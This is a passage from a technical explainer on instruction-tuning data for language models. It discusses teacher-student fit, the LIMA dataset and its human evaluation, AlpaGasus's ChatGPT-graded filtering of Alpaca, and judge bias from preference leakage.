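Here r is the average score a reward model gives the teacher's responses, L is the base model's average loss on those responses before training, and β, set to 3, controls how much L matters. If one teacher has r = 10 and L = 1.0, its CAR is 10/4, or 2.5. Another with r = 9 and L = 0.8 gets 9/3.4, or about 2.65, so it ranks higher despite its lower reward score.

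CAR's ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the ranking after actual training. The best reward model alone reached 0.87, so compatibility added very little to the prediction. Response quality, as a reward model measures it, explains most of the differences between these teachers.

### Choosing responses that fit the student

Later work selects a response for each instruction instead of using a single teacher for all of them. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced GRAPE, which collects several models' responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. That response has the lowest training loss, so by this measure the model has the least to learn from it, which makes the results rather surprising.

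On mathematics and coding tasks, GRAPE beat training on the responses of Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher in the pool, with all four base models, including by 2.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. In a second experiment, with 350,000 instructions from existing datasets, GRAPE beat choosing randomly among the same responses by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to unfamiliar responses pulling the model away from what it learned in pretraining, and argue that a few hundred thousand examples are too few to make up for the damage.

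A model's own responses should fit it best, but training on them can lower its scores. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset, which they attribute to a loss of variety. Xu and colleagues had seen the opposite with Gemma 2 2B, which learned best from its official instruction-tuned version. The two results may be compatible, because Google's finished assistant presumably wrote much better responses than a base model after one round of fine-tuning.

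Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, separated fit from correctness by keeping only mathematics questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on each teacher's answers, and the more accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. Since every answer was correct, the differences had to come from how the teachers explained their solutions.

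Their own method estimates how large a change each correct answer would force on the student:

cost = (1 − λ) · d_A² · ‖μ_A‖² + λ · d_A · d_Q · (μ_A · μ_Q)

The terms d_A and d_Q are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question, μ_A and μ_Q are averages of its internal representations of their tokens, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The formula gives a high value if the student assigns the answer a low probability. It also gives a high value if the answer's tokens have similar representations, because their effects on the student's parameters then tend to add up. The method picks at random from the group of answers with the lowest values, trains the student, and recalculates the values for the next round.

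With candidate answers from 30 teachers, this gave Qwen2.5 7B an average of 60.3 over six tests, against 56.8 for the best rival method. Choosing by perplexity, which is a simple function of d_A and close to GRAPE's criterion, gave only 31.5. That is hard to reconcile with GRAPE's success. It may matter that Hu and colleagues trained models that were already assistants, while Zhang and colleagues trained base models. Repetitive text may also be a cause, since it is easy to predict and so has low perplexity, while the ‖μ_A‖² term would penalise it. There is no agreed measure of "fit" yet, and different measures can give very different results.

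A mismatch between teacher and student can arise even within a model family. According to *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Qwen3-8B did slightly worse (1.94%) on one programming benchmark after training on data made with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B than after training on data made with Qwen3-8B itself.

Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, compared teachers for six languages other than English and trained 240 students. Neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark scores significantly predicted its value, a measure combining the quality of its data with its students' performance. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth of ten, behind Gemma 3 4B. Within the Gemma family, however, larger teachers ranked higher (27B, then 12B, then 4B), and Llama 3.1 70B was well ahead of the 8B version, so their table doesn't show Xu and colleagues' paradox. Size seems to have helped among otherwise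 similar models, with differences between families hiding the effect. Miranda and colleagues suggest a teacher from the student's own family as a default, if it is good at the target language.

### Where a stronger teacher still helps

Some developers train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of only its text. Results on teacher strength conflict for this method too. In Mistral's report *Ministral 3* (2026), models of 3 to 14 billion parameters gained nothing from a stronger teacher in pretraining but did gain from one afterwards, so Mistral used its larger Medium 3 model as the teacher for instruction tuning. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 4B student learned least from the largest of three Qwen3 teachers (8B, 14B and 32B) in all three settings tested, with one training run per combination.

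The clearest recent evidence for using a strong teacher comes from a task that weaker models often can't do. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trains models to write machine-checkable proofs of a program's correctness. After training on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the student solved 39% of the test problems within 100 attempts, compared with 15% after training on examples from the lightweight o4-mini. When it could debug its proofs and had 600 attempts, it solved 49% and 22%, respectively. Hu and colleagues had excluded this kind of advantage by keeping only questions that every teacher could answer. On harder problems, a teacher that can't find the solution can provide few useful examples, even if its style suits the student.

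## LIMA: 1,000 examples chosen and written by hand

The responses in Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 came from OpenAI's models. In May 2023, a team led by researchers at Meta AI tried using far fewer responses, written by people. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, the largest model in its family, on exactly 1,000 examples. The name, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", refers to both the dataset and the resulting model.

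LIMA tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost all its abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a style and format. If the hypothesis is right, a small dataset should be enough to make a good assistant.

### Where the examples came from

Three quarters of the examples came from websites where people answer questions or write for one another. The paper gives the average response length for each source, and multiplying it by the number of examples shows how much text each source contributed:

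| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Share of examples | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 20% | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | 20% | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 20% | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 15% | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 5% | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 20% | 10% |

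Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities, the most popular of which is about programming. The team dropped five niche communities and sampled from the rest with a "temperature" of 3 so that large communities would not crowd out small ones. This method usually gives a community with n questions a weight of n^(1/3), so a community with 1,000 times as many questions as another is sampled only ten times as often.

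Within each community, the team took the highest-scoring questions and the top answer to each. An answer had to pass four filters:

- It had a score of at least 10 from users' votes.
- It was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long.
- It did not use the first person ("I" or "my").
- It did not refer to other answers or to the site itself.

A script then removed links and images but kept code blocks and lists. The examples that passed include one that explains how a minimum differs from an infimum and one that answers whether the Millennium Falcon was mass-produced.

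Only the first filter has much to do with an answer's quality. The others select for style. An answer that begins "I ran into this at work last year" may be the best one on the page, but an assistant shouldn't talk like that. The 1,200-character minimum is about 200 words, so even the shortest Stack Exchange answer in LIMA is more than four times as long as the average Alpaca response.

wikiHow is a site with over 240,000 how-to articles. The team picked a category at random, then an article within it, and used the title as the prompt and the body as the response. One title is "How to be a lazy college student?" These articles are so long that they supply 362,200 of the dataset's roughly 685,000 response tokens. In the conventional loss every response token counts equally, so about half of what the model learned to imitate was the house style of a single website. The true share may be a little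 lower, because the training program cut texts off at 2,048 tokens and some of the articles were probably longer than that.

Reddit needed more care because witty or sarcastic comments there often get more votes than serious ones. The team picked 150 stories and poems from r/WritingPrompts by hand. They also took one random example from each of 50 tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of academic language-processing tasks. They lightly edited some of these examples.

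Zhou and colleagues wrote the last 200 examples themselves, basing the prompts on their own interests and those of their friends. Thirteen of these examples pair a harmful request with a full or partial refusal. The answers have a uniform tone and often acknowledge the question before answering it. One response, to someone nervous about a first academic conference, begins with reassurance, lists tips and ends with encouragement. The researchers found in preliminary experiments that this consistent format generally improved the model, and guessed that it helps the model to reason before it answers.

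Scripts selected 600 of LIMA's 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and these 600 contain 84% of the response tokens. People individually picked or wrote 350 of the other 400. LIMA therefore depends at least as much on well-moderated websites and a few simple rules as on manual selection and writing, though it has a reputation as a handmade dataset and the paper describes its examples as "carefully curated".

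LIMA is also larger than its 1,000 examples suggest. Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about six times as many tokens (4.4 million, as counted by Zheng and colleagues, against LIMA's 750,000).

### Fifteen epochs and a misleading perplexity

The team set up training for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or 469 updates, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. They added a new end-of-turn token after each message in the training data, which taught the model where to stop. They avoided the existing end-of-text token because pretraining might have given it other meanings. To limit overfitting, they used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's signals during training.

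Stanford had trained Alpaca for three epochs. With 15, a model may start to memorise its examples instead of learning something general from them. Researchers usually watch for this by measuring perplexity on examples they have kept out of the training set:

perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. The standard advice is to stop training when perplexity on the held-out examples begins to rise.

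This would have been bad advice for LIMA, because perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, but so did the grades that ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends with 7B and 30B models and with other mixtures of data. They therefore picked the final version by hand, comparing answers to 50 development prompts at different points between the fifth and tenth epochs. The released model thus had between 156 and 313 updates.

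The two measures can diverge because perplexity depends on the exact words somebody else wrote. The loss goes up if the model assigns one of those words a lower probability, even though it might have phrased the answer differently. A user sees only the model's own words, which can get better while its predictions of other people's text get worse.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how far this extends. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues trained base models on long step-by-step solutions. They held the number of updates at 51,200, so fewer examples meant more epochs. One model, Olmo3-7B, averaged 17% on three hard mathematics and science tests after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600. Its accuracy levelled off only when it could predict nearly every token of its training data. By then, its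 loss on held-out examples had already been rising.

Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers within the 30,000 tokens allowed. It finished only 24% of them after one epoch, but about 89% after 32. Too much repetition hurt, at least for a smaller model. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that about two epochs were enough on datasets from four business customers. With more epochs, the held-out loss rose, the judged quality of the answers did not improve, and the models became worse at following instructions in general. Adding new examples did not raise this limit. Among runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, those with a lower held-out loss tended to give better answers.

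The difference may lie in what the models still had to learn. Kopiczko and colleagues' base models could rarely complete a long solution at first, while O'Neill and colleagues' models could already follow instructions in general, an ability that narrow training could damage. LIMA looks more like the first case, since it had to turn a base model into an assistant with only 1,000 examples. Neither study used LIMA's data, so this is a guess.

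In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) report a separate finding, that low perplexity predicts good results from fine-tuning. They measured how predictable the training data was for the base model before fine-tuning, not how well the fine-tuned model predicted held-out text.

### The human study

Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with five other models on 300 test prompts. For each prompt, a crowd worker saw LIMA's answer and a rival's, and could call one of them significantly better or neither. The rivals were a 65B version of Alpaca that the team had trained, text-davinci-003 (which the paper calls DaVinci003), Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and GPT-4. The answers date from April 2023. These are the results in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the first three:

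| LIMA against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Equal or preferred | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 67 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 56 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 44 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 24 |

The paper's abstract gives the "equal or preferred" figures for LIMA against GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003. A critical forum post, *MetaAI*, objects that these figures count every tie in LIMA's favour. If ties are counted in GPT-4's favour instead, GPT-4 was equal or preferred in 82% of cases. The post estimates how the workers would have voted without the option of a tie, assuming that preferences follow a bell curve and that workers call a tie when their preference is weak. By this estimate, LIMA would have been preferred 29% of the time against GPT-4 and 64% against Alpaca 65B. By either count, LIMA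 lost clearly to GPT-4 and Claude.

LIMA did better against DaVinci003, but not by much. Assuming one vote per prompt, it won about 132 comparisons and lost 105. Excluding ties, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 49% to 62%, so the two models may have been equally good.

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative about datasets, because both models started from the same base model. LIMA won twice as often as it lost, a difference far too large to be chance. The cause is harder to determine, because LIMA's training responses came from people, answered different requests and were roughly ten times as long as Alpaca's, and the study did not correct for the length of the models' answers.

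GPT-4, given the same instructions as the workers, ranked the rivals similarly and favoured LIMA over Alpaca even more strongly (64% wins, 17% losses). It also preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. On a sample of 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time and the workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two called a tie.

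The researchers also graded 50 answers from LIMA, which they had built themselves. They rated 50% excellent and 38% acceptable, and judged that the other 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. With so few answers, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

For 43 of those 50 prompts, the training set contained something similar in format, such as another request for advice or another letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar tasks, the team added 13 prompts to the other seven. Of the 20 answers, 45% were excellent and 20% failed, which is close to the overall result, but the sample is very small. One unfamiliar prompt asked the model to order a large pizza from Domino's. LIMA's answer began with an agreement to do so and a link that was just the word "[Link]". It then gave some instructions for using the website, followed by a statement that the model could not place the order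 itself.

The test prompts may have favored LIMA. Seventy came from Reddit's r/AskReddit, and the researchers wrote the other 230. They had split into two groups, one writing training prompts and the other test prompts, to keep the two sets separate. But according to a footnote in the paper, there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, and their shared assumptions are visible in the data. LIMA, unlike Alpaca, had therefore been trained on the kind of question these researchers like to ask.

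### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on at least 2,000 examples per run, because training a model of that size on 1,000 had been less stable. Each model wrote five answers to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Training data (2,000 examples) | Prompts | Average grade |
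|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange with the filters | varied | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | all "how to" questions | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange without the filters | varied | 3.33 |

Filtered Stack Exchange scored 0.34 higher than wikiHow, which the team took as evidence that diverse prompts help, and 0.5 higher than unfiltered Stack Exchange, which they took as evidence that response quality helps. They then trained on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered examples, and the grades did not improve. They concluded that more examples help only if they also make the prompts more diverse while response quality stays the same.

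The evidence for diversity is the weakest of the three. Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in much more than the range of their prompts. wikiHow's responses are more than three times as long, its prompts are a tenth as long, and its articles read more like a manual than a reply. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could matter. A better test would compare two sets of Stack Exchange examples, one from a few communities and the other from all.

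The grading scale creates a more specific problem for the experiment on quality. Grade 3 is for a clear and complete answer that may lack detail, and grade 4 requires detail and additional information. All three averages fall between those two grades, so a filter that removes every response under 1,200 characters should raise the score even if it does nothing for accuracy. The scale also reserves its top grade for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and the team's script had deliberately kept lists. ChatGPT graded the answers half a point higher with all four filters applied, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from the votes, the length or the style.

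Correctness may matter less than expected for some kinds of data. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while the other scored 37.3%. It also scored higher on graduate-level science questions, 29.3% to 23.4%. This may be because the wrong answers came from harder problems, which gave the model more to learn from.

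The plateau in the quantity experiment is a clearer result, but a narrow one. ChatGPT graded a 7B model's answers as no more helpful when the model was trained on more examples from the same website. The experiment didn't test whether more examples from other sources would help, and the larger sets may have improved the model's knowledge or mathematics, which the grades barely measure. More data had raised Vicuna's MMLU score while barely changing its score from the judge. O'Neill and colleagues also found that tripling the number of new examples lowered the held-out loss in all their experiments, although a lower loss need not mean better answers.

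### Thirty dialogues and six formats

LIMA's 1,000 examples each consist of one request and one response. To test whether the model trained on them could still hold a conversation, Zhou and colleagues chatted with it ten times and graded each reply. LIMA referred back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges.

The team then added 30 dialogues to the dataset. They wrote ten of them and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations that started from the same prompts:

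| Grade | 1,000 examples (42 replies) | With 30 dialogues added (46 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Acceptable | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Failed | 35.7% | 2.2% |

In one conversation, a user asked where the model would go with a time machine, then asked it to turn the answer into a story and later to summarize the story in one sentence. The original LIMA chose the Apollo 11 landing. Its story mostly repeated its first answer, and its one-sentence summary was the opening line again. The version trained with dialogues wrote a story about ancient Egypt and suggested a title about ancient astronauts. When the user objected that the story had no aliens in it, the model agreed and explained where the idea had come from.

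One bad answer often leads to another, so the replies within a conversation are not independent, and the sample should be counted as ten conversations rather than 42 or 46 replies. Even so, the new version was significantly better in seven of the ten and never worse, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The main concern is that the graders were members of the team and may have known which version they were talking to.

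Zhou and colleagues argue that the model must have learned to converse in pretraining, because 30 dialogues are too few to teach this skill from scratch. That is plausible, since the web contains many conversations.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Early versions of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The team added six examples with such requirements, including a product page with set headings. The model then handled other structures, such as a marketing plan with five required parts, although the dataset contained no marketing plans. The evidence is a few test questions, two of which the paper prints.

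The published dataset includes the dialogues, and GAIR, the group that hosts it, lists 1,030 training examples and 300 test prompts, so studies that train "on LIMA" don't all use the same set. According to GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, the licence is CC BY-NC-SA, which forbids commercial use, or a stricter one where the original source requires it.

### What happened when others trained on LIMA

The forum post *MetaAI* also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks. One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better, because benchmark questions can leak into training data and many benchmarks have design faults. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested LIMA's data both ways.

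They fine-tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from the company MosaicML, on LIMA's single-turn examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on MosaicML's own instruction datasets, which have shorter answers and more academic tasks, such as questions about a passage. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts. These are the win rates against the same base model trained on LIMA alone:

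| Training data | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of MosaicML's data (5,000 examples for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 40.9% | 20.5% |
| All of MosaicML's data (59,300 for 7B, 56,200 for 30B) | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| The random subset plus LIMA | 65.1% | 46.7% |

LIMA beat datasets more than 50 times its size, as it had beaten Alpaca. Familiar test prompts can't fully explain this, because GPT-4 still judged the LIMA models better on 300 prompts from MosaicML's test set. Style might also explain it, since Jha and colleagues noticed that LIMA's models tended to write longer answers with more bullet points, and GPT-4 is known to rate answers higher for both.

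The table also shows that the plateau Zhou and colleagues found does not hold for every dataset. Going from 1,000 of MosaicML's examples to all 56,200 nearly doubled the 30B model's win rate, perhaps because MosaicML's examples come from many sources, while the plateau was found using only Stack Exchange data.

On a suite of 34 benchmarks the order was reversed. The LIMA models did better than the untuned base models but worse than those trained on MosaicML's data, especially in reading comprehension, a skill that data covers heavily. Models trained on the random subsets did as well as those trained on the full datasets. Jha and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so small differences in either test could be noise.

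To compare datasets at the same size, Harada and colleagues trained ten base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Random samples of Alpaca and of UltraChat, another machine-written dataset, generally improved the scores, while LIMA brought no substantial gains by comparison. Ten of the 12 benchmarks test things like knowledge, mathematics and code, so the results are weak evidence of how pleasant the answers are to read. With three of the base models, they also tried 20,000 examples, which gave no consistent gain in accuracy over 1,000.

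Both studies support the claim that about 1,000 examples can be enough, at least for benchmarks of this kind. But their small sets included random samples from ordinary datasets, which suggests that a model can do well on such tests without LIMA's careful selection of examples. Zhao and colleagues later beat LIMA in judged comparisons, where it had been strongest, using 1,000 examples chosen only for having the longest responses.

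## AlpaGasus: 9,229 Alpaca examples kept by an automatic grader

Zhou and colleagues chose or wrote much of LIMA by hand, but few teams can do this for a large dataset. Liu and colleagues report that Huawei's language experts spent 129 person-days examining and revising 6,000 of Alpaca's examples. At that rate, the whole dataset would have taken more than 1,100 person-days. In *AlpaGasus* (July 2023), Chen, Li and colleagues from the University of Maryland, Samsung and the University of Southern California instead had ChatGPT grade every Alpaca example, then trained LLaMA on those with the best grades.

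### The grading rule

The procedure has three steps:

1. A script puts an example's instruction, input and response into a prompt that requests a grade from 0 to 5 for the accuracy of the response.
2. ChatGPT writes the grade on the first line and an explanation below it.
3. The example stays in the dataset if its grade is at least 4.5.

As a formula, the filtered set is

S = {x ∈ V : G(x, p) ≥ τ}

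where V is the full dataset, x is one example, G(x, p) is the grade ChatGPT gives it in answer to the prompt p, and τ is the threshold. Chen and colleagues set τ to 4.5 after looking at the distribution of the grades. This kept 9,229 of the 52,002 examples, or 17.75%.

The paper's appendix prints some of the graded examples:

| Instruction and input | Response | Grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
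| True or false: The capital of France is London. | False. The capital of France is Paris | 5.0 | kept |
| Compare and contrast commercial banks and investment banks. | A comparison in six sentences | 4.0 | discarded |
| Design a company logo. | A marker for "no output" | 2.0 | discarded |
| Classify the item as either animal or vegetable: Banana | Animal: No, it's a vegetable. | 2.0 | discarded |

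The request for a logo is the kind of example the filter should remove, because a model trained on it would learn to answer with nothing. The banana example got a low grade because ChatGPT made a mistake. It wrote that the response had classified the banana as an animal, when the response had done the opposite. ChatGPT had to write the grade before the explanation, so it couldn't work through the example first.

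The comparison of banks lost a point mainly because it lacked specific examples and detail, and many other responses probably lost a point for the same reason. ChatGPT graded in half points, and about 39,000 examples received 4.0 or more, so about 30,000 must have received exactly 4.0, roughly 70% of everything the filter discarded. If the published examples are typical, most of the discarded responses were more or less correct but slightly lacking in detail, although Chen and colleagues present the filter as a way to remove incorrect and irrelevant responses.

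### Filtered, full and random sets

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B and 13B on the filtered set with the same settings they used for the full dataset. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets: Koala (180), Vicuna (80), WizardLM (218) and Self-Instruct (252). It scored each pair of answers twice, once in each order, on a scale from 1 to 10. A model won a prompt if its answer scored higher in both orders, or higher in one and equal in the other. If each model scored higher once, the result was a tie.

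To sum up the results on a set of prompts, Chen and colleagues used a winning score:

winning score = (wins − losses) / prompts + 1

Two equally good models each get a winning score of 1, and a model that wins every time gets 2. Dividing this score by 2 gives the win rate, with each tie counted as half a win.

The filtered set produced a better model than the full dataset on all four sets of prompts and at both model sizes. It also beat a set of 9,229 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. The comparison with the random set is better evidence that the grades are useful for choosing examples, because the number of examples and the length of training were the same. Training on the full dataset took more than five times as many updates.

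Three people also compared the 13B models trained on the filtered and full datasets, using 40 prompts from each test set. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered set had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses, for a winning score of (63 − 33) / 160 + 1, or 1.19. Excluding ties, its win rate is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 74%, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. The human study supports the filtered set over the full one, but it didn't include a model trained on random examples, so it doesn't separate the effect of the grades from that of training on less data.

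Chen and colleagues also trained 7B models on 3,000 and 6,000 examples drawn at random from the 9,229. Both models did worse on every test set than the one trained on all 9,229, and it took about 6,000 examples to match the full Alpaca dataset. They conclude that more examples help if the quality is high. But some of the difference may come from shorter training, since three epochs on 3,000 examples are only about 70 updates. Moon and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B did considerably worse after three epochs on 1,000 examples than after 15, and they suspect that many published comparisons use undertrained models.

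In the other experiment, they lowered the threshold to 4.0 and trained on the 39,000 examples that passed. On Koala and WizardLM, this model beat the one trained on the full dataset, but it had no advantage on Vicuna and Self-Instruct. Chen and colleagues see the gap between this model and AlpaGasus as a sign that low-quality data does harm. But the looser filter had already removed the 13,000 examples with the lowest grades, including the missing logo, without a consistent gain. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that repairing Alpaca's obvious errors had no consistent effect on judged answers. The gain became consistent only when the stricter filter also removed the 30,000 examples with a grade of 4.0.

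The 13B model also reached, on average, 90.1% of the "capacity" of its teacher, text-davinci-003, and 78.4% of ChatGPT's. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because they appear to be ratios of the scores GPT-4 gave the models' answers. A model that scored 7 on every prompt against a rival's 8 would reach 87.5% and still lose every comparison.

### The benchmark results

Chen and colleagues also ran four benchmarks with fixed answers: BBH (reasoning), DROP (questions about a passage that require some arithmetic or counting), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (knowledge).

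| Model and training data | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, filtered 9,229 | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
| 7B, random 9,229 | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, all 52,002 | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 13B, filtered 9,229 | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, random 9,229 | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B, all 52,002 | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

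The filtered set did better than the random one in all eight comparisons, and better than the full dataset on three of the four benchmarks. Most of these leads are tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the filtered set's lead over the random one is a single problem at either size.

On MMLU, by contrast, the models trained on the full dataset scored higher, by 2.1 points at 7B and 1.8 points at 13B. These are the largest differences between the filtered and full sets in the table, and because the test has about 14,000 questions, they are hard to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with Vicuna. Training on a random subset gave even lower scores, so filtering avoided some of the loss on this test that comes from using a smaller dataset.

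### Fewer coding examples

The WizardLM prompts are labeled by skill, with 29 skills in all. The 7B model trained on the filtered set did at least as well as the one trained on the full dataset on 22 skills, but had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. To find out why, Chen and colleagues counted the examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#. The full dataset had 718 and the filtered set had 85, so the filter removed 88.2% of them, compared with 82.3% of the dataset as a whole. A filter that grades each example separately can't keep the kinds of request in proportion, and Chen and colleagues advise keeping training data balanced across categories.

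The grader removed coding examples at a somewhat higher rate than average. At the average rate, 127 would have remained instead of 85, so most of the loss would also have happened with a random subset of the same size. The evidence that the model got worse at coding is also weak. The WizardLM prompts average only seven or eight per skill, and the model trained on the filtered set did no worse on HumanEval than the one trained on the full set.

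Liu and colleagues cite this loss as a reason to revise poor examples instead of discarding them. Their model, CoachLM, raised the share of high-quality examples in Alpaca from 17.7% to 78.9% while keeping the range of instructions. The 17.7% matches the share of Alpaca that AlpaGasus kept.

### Other datasets, graders and criteria

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with one thing changed at a time. GPT-4 judged the results on the same four sets of prompts:

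| What changed | Examples kept | Filtered set against the full one |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset: Dolly, 15,000 examples written by people | 2,996 | better |
| Dataset: Alpaca-GPT4 | 13,721 | better on two sets, similar on the others |
| Grader: Anthropic's Claude 2 | about 8,000 | better on three sets |
| Criterion: helpfulness instead of accuracy | about 2,000 | better on three sets |

In the last three cases, the filtered set also beat a random set of the same size. With LLaMA 2 as the base model, training on the original 9,229 examples again gave better results than training on all of Alpaca.

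The method also works on human-written data such as Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote. But on the benchmarks, much of the gain from filtering Dolly came from using less of it. The 13B model scored 26.94 on DROP after training on all 15,000 examples, 31.61 after training on 3,000 random ones and 34.24 after training on the filtered ones. The random subset accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement.

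Alpaca-GPT4 was a harder test because ChatGPT had to grade responses from a stronger model, GPT-4. It gave 4.5 or more to 26% of them, compared with 18% of text-davinci-003's, so it at least ranked the two teacher models in the expected order.

Surprisingly, a model trained on about 2,000 examples chosen for helpfulness beat one trained on the full dataset on three sets of prompts, while a model trained on about 6,000 chosen for accuracy had only matched it. One possible reason is that GPT-4, the judge, is told to assess answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A dataset chosen for helpfulness fits those criteria at least as well as one chosen for accuracy, so it may do better on this test without being better training data in general.

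### The training cost

Training the 7B model took 14 minutes on the filtered set instead of 80. At Amazon's hardware rental prices, the cost fell from $27.31 to $4.78 for the 7B model and from $225.28 to $40.96 for the 13B model. These savings come from the smaller size of the dataset, so a random subset of the same size would have saved as much.

These figures leave out the cost of grading. ChatGPT graded all 52,002 examples, at perhaps 300 to 400 tokens each. At OpenAI's 2023 price of about $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, this would have cost roughly $30 to $40, which is more than filtering saves on one 7B training run. Filtering saves money overall for larger models, or if many people train on the same filtered set.

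### Grader and judge from the same company

OpenAI made both the grader, ChatGPT, and the judge, GPT-4. If the two models tend to give high scores to the same kinds of answers, ChatGPT may have selected the examples that teach a model to write answers GPT-4 scores highly.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a related bias, the tendency of judges to favour models trained on a related model's responses. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's responses to 30,000 prompts and another on Gemini 1.5 Flash's, and had both teachers judge the two students. For each student they calculated

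bias = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and then averaged the two results. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the bias for that student would be 10/50, or 20%. The average was 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model. It fell to 8.9% when they only belonged to the same series and to 2.8% when they came from different series in one family. The bias is not universal, since for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero even when each model judged its own student.

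Such a bias is less of a concern for AlpaGasus. The same teacher, text-davinci-003, wrote the responses in both the filtered and full sets, and ChatGPT only chose which to keep, so any bias GPT-4 has toward that teacher's style should help both models. The model trained on the filtered set also won when Claude 2 was the grader, and people preferred it too. A bias within OpenAI's model family is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it won.

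A preference shared by models from different companies is harder to rule out. Claude 2 may have selected for detail and formatting as much as ChatGPT did. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt instructing GPT-4 to ignore length when judging, and the model trained on the filtered set kept its lead. This is only weak evidence against a shared preference for long answers, because GPT-4 may not have followed the instruction.

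### How reliable the grades are

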